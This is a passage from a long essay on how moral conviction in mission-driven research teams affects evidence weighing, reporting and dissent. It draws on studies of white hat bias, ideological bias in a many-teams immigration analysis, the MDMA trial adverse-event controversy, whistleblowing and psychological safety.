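|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it fully | 66% | 1.38 | 0.66 | Stop |
| Counts it at half strength | 86% | 0.57 | 0.86 | Carry on |
| Ignores it | 95% | 0.20 | 0.95 | Carry on |

The team that counts the audit at half strength lowers its confidence, and its members may sincerely feel that they have taken the bad news into account. But they make the same decision as a team that ignored the audit, and the true expected loss from that decision is more than twice that of stopping. A smaller discount can have the same effect, because any weight below about 68% of full strength leaves the team more than 80% sure.

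An outsider could not tell from the decision alone that anything had gone wrong. The rival explanation would also fit, since a team that gave the audit its full weight would still end up 86% sure if it had started out 98.4% sure, perhaps for excellent reasons. The team could settle the question for itself by writing down, before the audit, how sure it is that the screening works and how probable each possible result would be if it did and if it didn't. These estimates are hard to reconstruct after the audit.

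The half-strength figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a committed research team discounts unwelcome results. People do often update less than Bayes' rule requires. Dickinson and Villeval (2025), in *Belief Updating About Moral Norms*, gave 450 Americans a series of signals about whether certain statements were true and told them that each signal was right three times out of four. Such a signal has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, so it should move someone from 50% to 75%. At half strength, it would move them to about 63%. Participants updated less than the rule requires, but they gave equal weight to signals that a statement was true and signals that it was false. It made no overall difference whether the statements described members of the participants' own political party.

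A person who discounts all evidence equally will still reach the right answer eventually, because more evidence makes up for the caution. Discounting only the bad news is much worse. A team that starts out 50% sure and gets three good results and three bad ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 in its own direction, should end up back at 50%. If it counts the good results fully and the bad ones at half strength, it ends up 97% sure. More testing with the same mix of results would make the team even more confident, and it could truthfully say that it had considered every result.

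### What high stakes should change

Children's lives already have an influence through the 80% threshold, so they should have no further influence on how the team reads an audit, though saying so may sound callous. Philosophers of science discuss the role of such stakes under the name of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim when the evidence is incomplete.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid moral judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide how much is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

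Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report a probability, such as 66%, instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this and said that a scientist who reports 66% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 66%.

Heather Douglas later showed that the problem also arises much earlier in research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Someone has to classify the borderline cases, and a mistake may harm the public or burden industry needlessly, depending on its direction. Douglas thinks values may legitimately help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but must not replace evidence.

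For the malaria team, concern for children can justify setting the threshold at 80% instead of 50%, but not changing a 66% estimate to 86%. Borderline readings are harder to handle. If the person who classifies them leans toward caution, she should tell the people who will make the decision. Otherwise they may add their own safety margin and count the same concern twice.

Cusimano notes that theories of knowledge differ on whether moral considerations may legitimately affect what people believe. A spouse may be justified in thinking better of her husband than the evidence warrants. But it is hard to see what would justify similar optimism in a team whose beliefs determine which children receive a dangerous drug, since the children gain nothing from it.

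In practice, people don't keep the two questions apart, and it can be hard to separate them in experiments too. In the last of their 2023 studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo asked 800 people about real research on puberty blockers for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Some read that the patients' psychological functioning had improved after two years, and others read that their gender dysphoria had not improved. Compared with participants who worried more about teenagers going without care they needed, those who worried more about teenagers regretting treatment were less likely to accept the first finding and more likely to accept the second. This held after the researchers accounted for what participants had expected. About three-quarters of participants thought they had given these worries the right weight.

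Cusimano and Lombrozo count this as bias because they define bias as any influence unrelated to accuracy, but they take no position on whether people ought to reason this way. Rudner could have defended some of these participants, since someone who withholds belief because a mistake would hurt people may only be asking for more evidence. The responses in the tipping experiment are harder to defend on those grounds. Participants rated the study's quality lower, and most of the features they rated, such as whether the customers were representative, had nothing to do with how much harm the conclusion might do.

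Inductive risk often gives people with an important mission a reason to be stricter with themselves. If wrongly relying on the screening were 20 times as bad as wrongly stopping, the team would need to be just over 95% confident in the screening to rely on it, and so should not have relied on it even before the audit. The more lives a project affects, the more evidence its members should want before they trust their own safeguards, at least where the main danger is that the project does harm.

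Delay can also lead to deaths, and a team that believes in its drug will be quick to point this out. If stopping by mistake were as bad as relying on a failed safeguard, the threshold would be 50%, and 66% would be plenty. This argument is legitimate and sometimes correct. But the estimate of how much harm a delay would do depends on how good the drug is, and it usually comes from the same people who believe in the drug. If they persuade themselves that relying on a failed safeguard is only twice as bad as stopping by mistake, instead of four times, the threshold drops to 67%. An honest reading of the audit leaves them at 66%, so they would need to discount the audit only slightly to carry on.

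## Research findings bent toward a good cause

The third of the five steps is telling other people about the evidence once the team has weighed it. The malaria team could read its audit fairly and still write a summary that opens with the clinics where the screening worked and puts the others in an appendix. Every sentence in that summary might be accurate. Much of the evidence on weighing came from students and members of the public, but for this step there is also evidence about what researchers publish.

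### White hat bias

In *White hat bias*, Cope and Allison (2010) gave this name to the distortion of research to serve ends that people may see as righteous. The name refers to the white hats that heroes wore in old Western films.

Researchers examined how other scientists had cited two studies of sugary soft drinks and obesity. In a passage quoted in Lusk's *Do Scientists Mislead?*, they explain that each study had statistically significant results on some measures of weight and non-significant results on others. A later author could therefore choose which ones to mention. The researchers reviewed 165 papers that cited the first study and 41 that cited the second, according to FoodNavigator's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009). They judged that 84.3% of the first group and 66.7% of the second described the results in a misleadingly positive way, to varying degrees, which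 made the case against soft drinks look stronger than it was.

These shares are high, but Cope and Allison picked two studies that were easy to misreport, so the figures don't show how often nutrition scientists misreport research in general, or why these authors did. Someone in a hurry may copy a claim from an abstract, or from another paper that got it wrong. Cope and Allison offered righteous zeal only as a conjecture. Testing it would require measuring how strongly the citing authors felt about soft drinks and checking whether the most committed made the most mistakes.

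Their evidence on breastfeeding was less systematic. According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *White-Hat Bias Skews Obesity Research*, they found several examples of authors who included some data and left out other data in a way that favored the idea that breastfeeding protects against obesity. They also found signs of publication bias on both topics, with studies less likely to be published if they did not show soft drinks to be bad or breastfeeding to be good.

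An obvious objection is that Cope and Allison had ties to the food industry. Cope had recently accepted a job with a soy ingredients company, and the American Beverage Association publicized their findings in *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*. Allison told FoodNavigator that none of his industry contacts had prompted the research, and the paper also lists support from the US National Institutes of Health. Anyone can check the count without relying on his word, by reading the two studies and the papers that cite them. The ties matter more for the parts that required judgment, such as which studies to examine and how much omission counts as misleading.

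Others have since applied the label more widely. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* cites a study that linked vaping to heart attacks, although many of the heart attacks had happened years before the person started vaping. The journal later retracted the study. This resembles Gelman's coding error, because nobody has a reason to check the dates when a result fits expectations. But the entry also counts autism researchers' prioritizing of diagnosis over support as white hat bias, which is a disagreement about what to study and need not involve misreporting. If the term covers every project whose values a critic dislikes, it stops being useful for finding errors.

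### Findings that researchers keep back

Researchers can also mislead by leaving out a finding. Clark, Jussim, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that scientists often suppress research themselves. The three main motives they propose are self-protection, kindness toward colleagues, and concern for the well-being of social groups. Pesquisa FAPESP describes what they call benevolent censorship, in which a mentor or department head tries to protect a junior researcher's career by warning them about the risks of publishing on a politically sensitive subject. As a result, the finding may never be published.

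The paper is a perspective article, so it mainly argues a position and proposes further research, but it draws on some documented evidence. Inside Higher Ed notes that it cites a survey of faculty at four-year American institutions, in which 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. It also uses data from nonprofits that record attempts to punish researchers for their work. These sources show that researchers hold back and that people target them. They are much less informative about motive, because the gap in the literature is the same whether a scientist keeps quiet to protect a minority or to protect her job.

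They also do not show that suppression does more harm than good. Clark and colleagues accept that its benefits may sometimes outweigh its harms and say that nobody has yet measured either.

Most of the paper's 39 authors also have a cause. Heterodox Academy (2023), a group that campaigns for open inquiry and a range of viewpoints in universities, announced that 24 of them were its members. When a critic published an objection, one of the co-authors, al-Gharbi (2023), said the critic had displayed the behavior that the paper described. That may be true, but treating every objection as another example of the behavior would leave no way to argue against the paper.

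Experiments on peer review provide firmer evidence that researchers' values affect what gets published. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which Norwegian researchers evaluated a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. Everyone saw the same study design, but the experimenters randomly varied whether the conclusion had left-liberal implications. Researchers who read the left-liberal version rated the design more highly. This is another example of biased assimilation, here among members of the profession that decides what journals publish.

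### Seventy-one teams and one question

Usually, nobody can tell what a study would have found if someone with different values had run it. One large experiment came close to showing this by giving 71 teams the same data and asking them whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. The organizers first asked all 158 researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, and did their own analyses. Together they estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

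The organizers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. One of them, Nate Breznau, later reached the opposite conclusion with the economist George Borjas. Their paper, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), reports that teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. After adjustments for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between an anti-immigration team and a pro-immigration one was equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd.

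The two analyses differ partly over what to hold constant. The original compared teams that had made similar technical choices. But if a researcher's views affect her results by influencing those choices, this comparison removes that effect.

Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to a combination of five choices:

- whether to merge attitudes to several programs into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals
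- whether to use a type of model that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

A competent researcher could defend either option for each of the five choices. Yet only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. The five choices accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap between the two sides. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the models without the results, rated moderate teams higher on average than either side, though the raters may simply have preferred conventional methods.

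Borjas and Breznau suggest that a researcher may keep trying models until one gives a result she likes, and then stop. If she would have kept looking after a result she disliked, her views have influenced the finding, even though she was not dishonest and reported her last model accurately. The experiment did not record which models the teams tried and abandoned, so this explanation remains a guess.

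The finding is in serious doubt. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. The analysis adjusts for each team's mix of disciplines, and four teams were each the only one in its category. The adjustment absorbs everything distinctive about such a team, so the team can't contribute to the estimated effect of ideology. These four teams had produced 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl reclassified the disciplines so that the four teams contributed to the estimate, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that they also ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original version and two close variants.

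Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied quickly in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, calling the claim of a coding error "simply false" and saying that nothing in the critique warranted a correction. Their original paper had reported its own 883 versions of the analysis, 88% of which showed an effect at a looser threshold for significance. Each side therefore ran many reasonable-looking analyses and got the answer it was defending, which is roughly the behavior the original paper describes in researchers.

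The critics seem right that the result is fragile, since it depends on how one classifies four teams, whether or not the original classification was an error. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration. Before any adjustment, the average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration ones, a gap of 0.033. The gap grew to 0.085 mainly because of the adjustment for disciplines. But with so few anti-immigration teams, failing to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none. The experiment also measured policy preferences rather than moral conviction, and the researchers had little at stake in the answer.

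### The MDMA trials

The Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) is a nonprofit that has tried for decades to turn MDMA, or ecstasy, into a medicine. Rick Doblin founded it in 1986, the year after the United States criminalized the drug. According to MAPS (2026), donations paid for its research on MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from the early 1990s until 2022. MAPS also set up a company, later named Lykos Therapeutics, to bring the treatment to market.

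The company ran two large trials in which everyone received psychotherapy plus either MDMA or a placebo. According to Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025), symptom scores fell by about 24 points on a scale from 0 to 80 with MDMA in both trials, and by about 14 and 15 points with the placebo. In the second trial, more than 70% of the MDMA group no longer qualified for a diagnosis of PTSD, compared with 48% of the placebo group. Existing drugs leave many patients ill, so these results gave people who believed in the treatment good reason to be excited.

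In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration asked a committee of outside advisers to assess the evidence. The agency wrote in its briefing document, FDA (2024), that participants appeared to improve quickly and lastingly, but that it was hard to judge how much MDMA had helped because its effects are so noticeable. About 90% of participants given the drug and 75% of those given the placebo correctly guessed which they had received. Hope may have added to the improvement in the drug group, and disappointment may have reduced it in the placebo group. The sizes of these two effects are unknown, but if each accounted for three points, the drug's own effect in the first trial would be four points instead of ten.

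This problem would arise even with neutral researchers. The more serious allegations concerned how they handled unfavorable reports. In 2024, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that assesses new treatments, relayed concerns that therapists had encouraged favorable reports from patients and discouraged negative ones, including reports of substantial harm. Speakers at the committee's public hearing also questioned how the trials were run and whether staff had recorded adverse events properly.

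FDA advisers voted 9 to 2 that the evidence did not show Lykos's MDMA treatment for PTSD to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks (Pharma Manufacturing, *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug*, 2024). The FDA rejected the application in August 2024 and asked for another large trial. Lykos then cut about 75% of its staff (AJMC, 2024).

The FDA's rejection letter, made public a year later (FDA, 2025), confirms part of what the critics had said. The second trial's protocol required staff to record any medical occurrence as an adverse event, whether or not it seemed related to the drug. But the company's training slides and safety manual defined adverse events as undesirable ones, "NOT positive or favorable effects", so staff did not record experiences such as euphoria. The FDA wanted these recorded because a drug that makes people euphoric may be open to abuse, and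 because it needed to know how long patients remained impaired. It called this "systematic training" and wrote that it raised doubts about the safety data as a whole. Inspectors also found several other unreported adverse events at two or more sites, according to a passage quoted in Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics’ MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)*.

A therapist could have followed this training sincerely. If she believed that euphoria was part of how patients healed, she would not have felt that she was hiding anything by leaving it off the form. A colleague who checked her forms against the manual would not have found a mistake either, because the error was in the manual.

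It's less clear why the manual was wrong. Belief in the treatment is one possible explanation. The June briefing document offers a more mundane one, that people normally understand "adverse" to mean unwelcome, but this is less persuasive because the agency had specifically advised the company to collect these events. Money is a third possibility, since the company's future depended on approval. The letter doesn't attribute a motive or say that anyone deliberately concealed harm. It recommends an independent audit of all the records, including the recordings of treatment sessions, to look for further unreported events.

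Within days of the rejection, the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers based on MAPS's earlier and smaller trials. The editors cited protocol violations at one site that amounted to unethical conduct. They said the authors confirmed that they knew about the violations when they submitted the papers, but had neither told the journal nor removed the site's data. Lykos disagreed with the retractions and maintained that the papers were scientifically sound. Whether or not the violations affected the results, the authors failed to disclose a known problem. That failure concerned the earlier trials and does not show that the two later ones were unsound.

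In defense of the work, MAPS accused the agency of changing its advice about study design, according to Psychiatric Times (2025). But the agency insisted that it had told Lykos to collect all of the missing events, according to Psychedelic Alpha. Doblin said in August 2026 that the data were valid and that staff had reported adverse events accurately, "though positive adverse events had not been gathered at that time". He added that therapists had also given the placebo group high-quality care. His concession about positive events matches the letter, but his claim of accurate reporting is hard to reconcile with the unreported events that inspectors found.

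The company, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, resubmitted its application in August 2026 without running a new large trial (HCPLive, 2026). On October 5, *Q3 2026 Recap* (Derman, 2026) still listed the resubmission as the latest step. The treatment may still work well, but even then the missing records would have delayed it, which is a poor result for people who wanted to get it to patients.

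### Conviction compared with money

*Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research* (2018) set out to compare the effects of a good cause on soft drink research with those of commercial funding, though the comparison is rough. It examined 133 articles published between 2001 and 2013. Separate groups of researchers classified the articles' funding and their conclusions. Of the independent studies, 82% reached a strong or qualified conclusion that sugary drinks harm health, compared with 7% of the studies with industry ties.

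The paper concludes that the industry-related research was biased. It probably was, but the gap of 75 percentage points can't by itself show how much of the distortion came from each side. If unbiased researchers would have found harm in 60% of these studies, the independent studies found it 22 points too often and the industry studies 53 points too rarely. If the unbiased figure were 30%, those errors would be 52 and 23 points. The two biases would be equal at 44.5%. Scientists came to agree during this period that sugary drinks are harmful, which suggests a higher figure and therefore that more of the distortion came from industry. But that agreement isn't fully independent evidence if white hat bias affected the research behind it.

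The effect of money is easier to isolate because funders have different interests. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had results that favored sweeteners, compared with 1 of the 23 without industry sponsorship. All four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavorable conclusions. Because the conclusions followed sponsors' interests in both directions, sponsorship is a more likely explanation for the pattern than the facts about sweeteners, even with so few reviews.

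At least 14 of the 23 independent reviews were also more positive in their conclusions than in their findings, since 15 reached favorable conclusions but only one had favorable results. Industry sponsorship did not cause this, and there is no sign that commitment to a moral cause did either.

An older comparison, *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, found that articles on common drinks were about four to eight times as likely to favor the sponsor's financial interests when industry had paid for all of the work. No comparable figure exists for conviction, because nobody has sorted a body of research by how strongly its authors believed in the cause. Cope and Allison's 84.3% describes how scientists cited one study and has no comparison group of indifferent authors, so it is not comparable.

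Commercial funding has the better-documented effect, and in nutrition it looks large, but it may be better documented partly because it is much easier to study. Papers usually state who funded them but rarely mention that an author has spent years campaigning for a tax on soft drinks. Financial disclosure is also incomplete, and authors' financial conflicts went undisclosed in 13 of 31 sweetener reviews. Catalog of Bias recommends that researchers declare advocacy and similar commitments alongside their financial interests. In a group like MAPS, where nearly everyone shares the commitment, outsiders could take such a declaration as a reason to check the work, but members would learn nothing new from it.

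## Whether committed members speak up and are heard

The best argument that conviction helps a group correct its errors is that committed members may be more willing to speak up. Suppose a nurse at Lykos had noticed that the safety manual defined adverse events too narrowly. To get it corrected, she would have had to tell colleagues who had spent years trying to get the treatment approved, and they would have had to accept that she might be right. Someone who saw the work as just a job might not have bothered.

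### Dissent by the most loyal members

The psychologist Dominic Packer developed a version of this argument in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*. Earlier research had found that strong identifiers, people who see membership in a group as part of who they are, tend to follow its norms more closely than other members do. Packer accepts this, but in his normative conflict model he argues that strong identifiers challenge a norm when they think it harms the group, which he calls dissent. Weak identifiers who see the same harm have less reason to make the effort, so they are more likely to keep quiet or leave, which he calls disengagement.

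Suppose the malaria team's reports leave out patients who stop taking the drug. A doctor who helped found the team and a programmer on a short contract both realize this makes the drug look safer than it is. The model predicts that the doctor will object because she fears for the team's work, and that the programmer will finish his contract without saying anything. But if neither had seen a problem, the doctor would have followed the practice more faithfully than the programmer.

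*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reported four studies that supported the model. In the first, people recalled past disagreements in their groups, and strong identifiers said they had spoken up for the group's sake. Because this is a flattering way to remember oneself, the experiments are stronger evidence. In two of them, strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. In later experiments, weak identifiers who broke with a norm tended to distance themselves from the group, while strong identifiers did not.

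People outside the group may find it hard to tell dissent from disengagement. A researcher who resigns from OpenAI or Anthropic over safety, for example, may have lost faith in the company because she cares so much about its stated mission.

The main weakness of this argument for conviction is that the experimenters prompted people to think about harm. The model predicts what committed members do once they believe something is wrong, when they have already completed the first two of the five steps. Conviction seems to make those two steps harder. But a team leader could copy the experimenters and ask the doctor how leaving out those patients might damage the project.

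### Standing alone against a majority

Packer studied attachment to a group, whereas moral conviction is attachment to a view and might help a person keep that view when everyone else disagrees. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues tested this with 100 Australian students who wanted their government to apologize to Aboriginal people for past policies. The researchers showed them invented figures in which 85% of students at their university either agreed or disagreed with them. Students whose position had a strong moral basis said they would be more comfortable speaking out when they were in the minority.

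The researchers then asked the students whether a newspaper could print their opinions with their full names. Those with a stronger moral basis for their opinions were more willing, but being in the minority no longer made them bolder. Only 35% of all the students showed much desire to be published, and their earlier ratings of how comfortable they would feel poorly predicted whether they agreed to it. In a second experiment, on voluntary euthanasia, people with a stronger moral basis were again more willing to be published. But among people who expected the law to change in their favor, those with a strong moral basis were more willing when they thought the majority agreed with them.

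Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, put students under more direct pressure. They analyzed 163 students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student expected to discuss the issue with four others, who were fictitious, and first exchanged opinions with them by computer. In one condition, all four supported torture, and in the other, one slightly opposed it. The student always answered last.

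In front of the group, 80% of the students expressed less opposition than they had before the session. Their average moved from −2.28 to −0.20 on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). They gave almost the same answers in private afterwards (−0.23), so they weren't just being polite.

Students with stronger moral convictions moved less toward supporting torture. Each extra point on the five-point conviction scale went with 0.32 points less movement, after the researchers controlled for how certain the students were, how important the issue was to them and how religious their view was. The effect was modest, explaining an extra 2% of the variation in answers. If the relationship is linear, an otherwise average student with the strongest possible conviction would still have moved about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the average student.

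Having one ally reduced the movement by 0.86 points, even though the ally was only slightly opposed to torture. A reduction that large otherwise went with nearly three extra points of conviction. The ally's effect is also more clearly causal, because the researchers decided which students had an ally but could only measure conviction. The malaria team's epidemiologist would therefore do well to show her figures to one sympathetic colleague before the meeting. A colleague who shares her doubts may help her more than a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the plan whatever they think of it.

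Aramovich and colleagues argue that people with moral convictions resist group pressure because they don't want the approval of those who disagree and don't think the group can teach them anything about the issue. The students who held out are easy to admire because they were resisting a group that favored torture, but the explanation doesn't require them to be right. If most of the malaria team is morally certain about the drug, the same explanation implies that they will resist the epidemiologist, who may not have allies as they do.

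### Fairness, loyalty and whistleblowing

Someone whose colleagues won't listen can report the problem to a person inside or outside the organization who has the authority to act. Psychologists call this whistleblowing. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argue that it creates a conflict between the moral values of fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which requires favoring one's own group.

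In the first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). In two experiments, with 142 and 151 people, the researchers then tried to change participants' priorities by having them write about why being just is more important than being loyal, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favor of justice were more willing to report offenses (d of 0.47 and 0.36).

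The essays had the largest effect when the offender was close to the participant. In the first of these experiments, willingness to report a family member averaged 4.44 out of 7 after the essay on justice and 3.56 after the one on loyalty. For strangers, the averages were 5.48 and 5.37. Loyalty may therefore discourage researchers most from reporting close colleagues, whose work they are also best placed to check.

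These crimes were hypothetical, and some participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. In the last study, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw careless work supposedly submitted by another worker. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that the worker had broken the rules and to recommend a ban from future studies (d = 0.37). This is closer to real reporting, but the participants risked nothing by speaking up and didn't know the person they were reporting.

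*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, of whom 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the previous year. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 did not report it at all. The researchers left out the rest, most of whom had told only friends, family or co-workers.

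The researchers compared 14 possible predictors of reporting. The strongest was concern for others, which they measured with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me". Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32. Each extra point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, multiplied the odds by 0.88. About 57% of the people in this comparison had reported the problem. For someone with a 57% chance of reporting, an extra point of concern for others would raise that chance to about 64%, while an extra point of concern about loyalty would lower it to about 54%.

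Fear of reprisal predicted whether employees said they would report wrongdoing in the future, but not whether they said they had reported it in the past. Employees who doubted the seriousness or proof of wrongdoing were less likely to report it. Those who thought their organization was fair were more likely to report wrongdoing and, when they did, more likely to report it within their agency rather than to an outside body such as Congress or the news media.

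Employees in the federal survey described their values after they had decided whether to report wrongdoing, so those who had reported it may have exaggerated their concern for others. Dungan and colleagues addressed this in a second study by asking 150 workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were the only significant predictors, but these workers were only saying what they would do. In the federal survey, the effect of loyalty also became marginal when the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was.

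A more basic limit is that the comparison includes only employees who had recognized wrongdoing. If devotion to public service also made some people less likely to notice waste in a program they loved, the comparison would leave those people out. The result is good evidence that people who care about the public are more likely to report a problem they have recognized, but it provides little evidence about whether they are more likely to correct errors overall.

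The survey also separates concern for the organization from concern for society, a distinction that may be hard to draw in a mission-driven group. Members of the malaria team may believe that a scandal would cost them their funding and leave children without the drug. Loyalty to the team and concern for children would then both be reasons to stay silent. The two mix even in the survey, where Dungan and colleagues measured concern for others partly by asking whether employees would make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency".

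Loyalty can also encourage people to speak up. The same paper cites an experiment in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report wrongdoing, the opposite of what Waytz and colleagues found. People may disagree about what loyalty requires. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) notes that groups think better of members who seem loyal, but that researchers have paid less attention to how dissenters see their own loyalty. The epidemiologist may think she is the most loyal person in the group and be surprised that her colleagues disagree.

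### Why colleagues dislike the person who refuses

People often admire someone who refuses to take part in something wrong, but they admire that person less if they took part themselves. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) showed this in four studies. In one, students chose the most likely burglar from three suspects, and the evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. The students then saw the response of a supposed earlier participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose because the task was offensive. *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) reports that people who had not done the task themselves preferred the participant who refused, while those who had already accused the Black suspect disliked that person.

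Participants seem to have disliked the rebel because the refusal felt like a reproach. In the third study, their dislike came from expecting the rebel to look down on them. In the fourth, the dislike disappeared if they had first written about a trait or value important to them. Monin and colleagues concluded that rebels threaten other people's belief in their own goodness, and that people who feel secure in that belief have less need to reject rebels.

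The Reproducibility Project, which repeated experiments from 100 psychology papers, reran the fourth study with 75 people online. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) turns the data into a statistics exercise and leaves students to work out whether the writing task helped. The answer can't settle much either way, because the two groups that saw a rebel had only 27 and 28 members, so the comparison would miss a medium effect (a d of 0.5) more than half the time. Later experiments on the dislike itself support the original explanation. They suggest that people react to both the moral stand and the rebellion, so the epidemiologist could probably reduce, but not remove, her colleagues' hostility by presenting her figures without moral language.

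Nobody in these studies had spent years on a cause. Members of a devoted team may react worse, because an objection suggests that their life's work has hurt the people they wanted to help. But they may also feel secure about their own goodness, as participants did after writing about their values, and so listen more easily. I expect the first effect to be stronger when the objection is about the project itself, but these experiments don't test this.

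In three experiments, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) found that people responded more warmly to moral objectors at work when the objectors had more formal power, partly because people expect leaders to take a stand. A junior scientist who has found a serious problem may therefore get a warmer response if the head of the laboratory raises it.

### Psychological safety

The management scholar Amy Edmondson studies whether people expect their colleagues to punish them for speaking up. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or questioning a plan. She measured it by asking people how strongly they agreed, for example, that their team often holds mistakes against those who make them.

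Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and seeking feedback, and this learning appeared to explain why they also performed better. She distinguished safety from closeness, because members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreement to protect their friendships. Members of a devoted research group can easily be close and still not feel safe disagreeing with each other.

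In her earlier research on drug errors in hospitals, she expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. This was probably because their staff were more willing to report errors. A team with few recorded errors may therefore be careful, or its members may be afraid to report mistakes.

The same is true of silence in a meeting. Suppose the head of the malaria team thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious problem with a plan and asks six colleagues for objections. If there is a problem, each has a 50% chance of noticing it. On a safe team, someone who notices will speak up 90% of the time, so if nobody does, the chance of a problem falls to below 1%. On a frightened team, where someone who notices speaks up only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 16%. The calculation assumes that people notice problems independently and never raise false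 alarms. If shared conviction makes them all overlook the same problem, silence is weaker evidence that the plan is sound, even on a safe team.

The broader evidence mostly links psychological safety with learning. In the meta-analysis *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They found that people who felt safer shared more information and did more to learn from their work. In *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, Sanner and Bunderson (2015) found that safety and learning were more strongly linked when the work was complex and required creativity, as in most research.

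But much of this evidence comes from surveys that ask the same people about safety and learning at the same time. A team may come to feel safe because it handles mistakes well, and contented employees may rate everything highly. The measures of information sharing and learning also cover much more than reporting errors. Safety makes speaking up less risky, but people still need a reason to do it, which conviction may provide. A team that has both should hear about more of the problems its members recognize.

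### When commitment leads to dissent and when it leads to silence

In earlier studies, employees who were strongly attached to their employer sometimes broke rules for the organization's benefit more than others did, and sometimes less. *Loyal rebels* (2017) used Packer's model to explain these conflicting results. Among working adults, attachment predicted more of this rule-breaking only when they were very uncomfortable with the gap between how the organization behaved and how they thought it should.

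Fear for the group's future seems to have a similar effect. *To dissent and protect* tested this partly with American Republicans who disagreed with their party's usual position. The results supported the researchers' prediction that strongly attached members would be more willing to dissent than weakly attached ones only if the position made them worry about the party's future. In a research group such as the malaria team, this fear can give members a reason to report an error or to hide it, depending on whether they expect the hidden error or the report to ruin the project.

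Whether people report wrongdoing also depends on which group they have in mind. van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers are often torn between loyalty to their immediate colleagues and loyalty to a wider group, such as the whole organization or society. Reminding employees of the wider group may make reporting easier. Waytz and colleagues similarly suggest describing whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty". But the narrower loyalty is strong. In separate research on US federal employees, members of close-knit groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by one of their own, but more likely to report an outsider.

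A group can also treat dissent as part of loyalty. *Deviant but desirable* proposes that groups reject dissenters less when they value independence, because members expect one another to disagree. Many scientists would say that their laboratory values independence. Whether it does depends on how they treat someone who questions the project as well as someone who questions a measurement.

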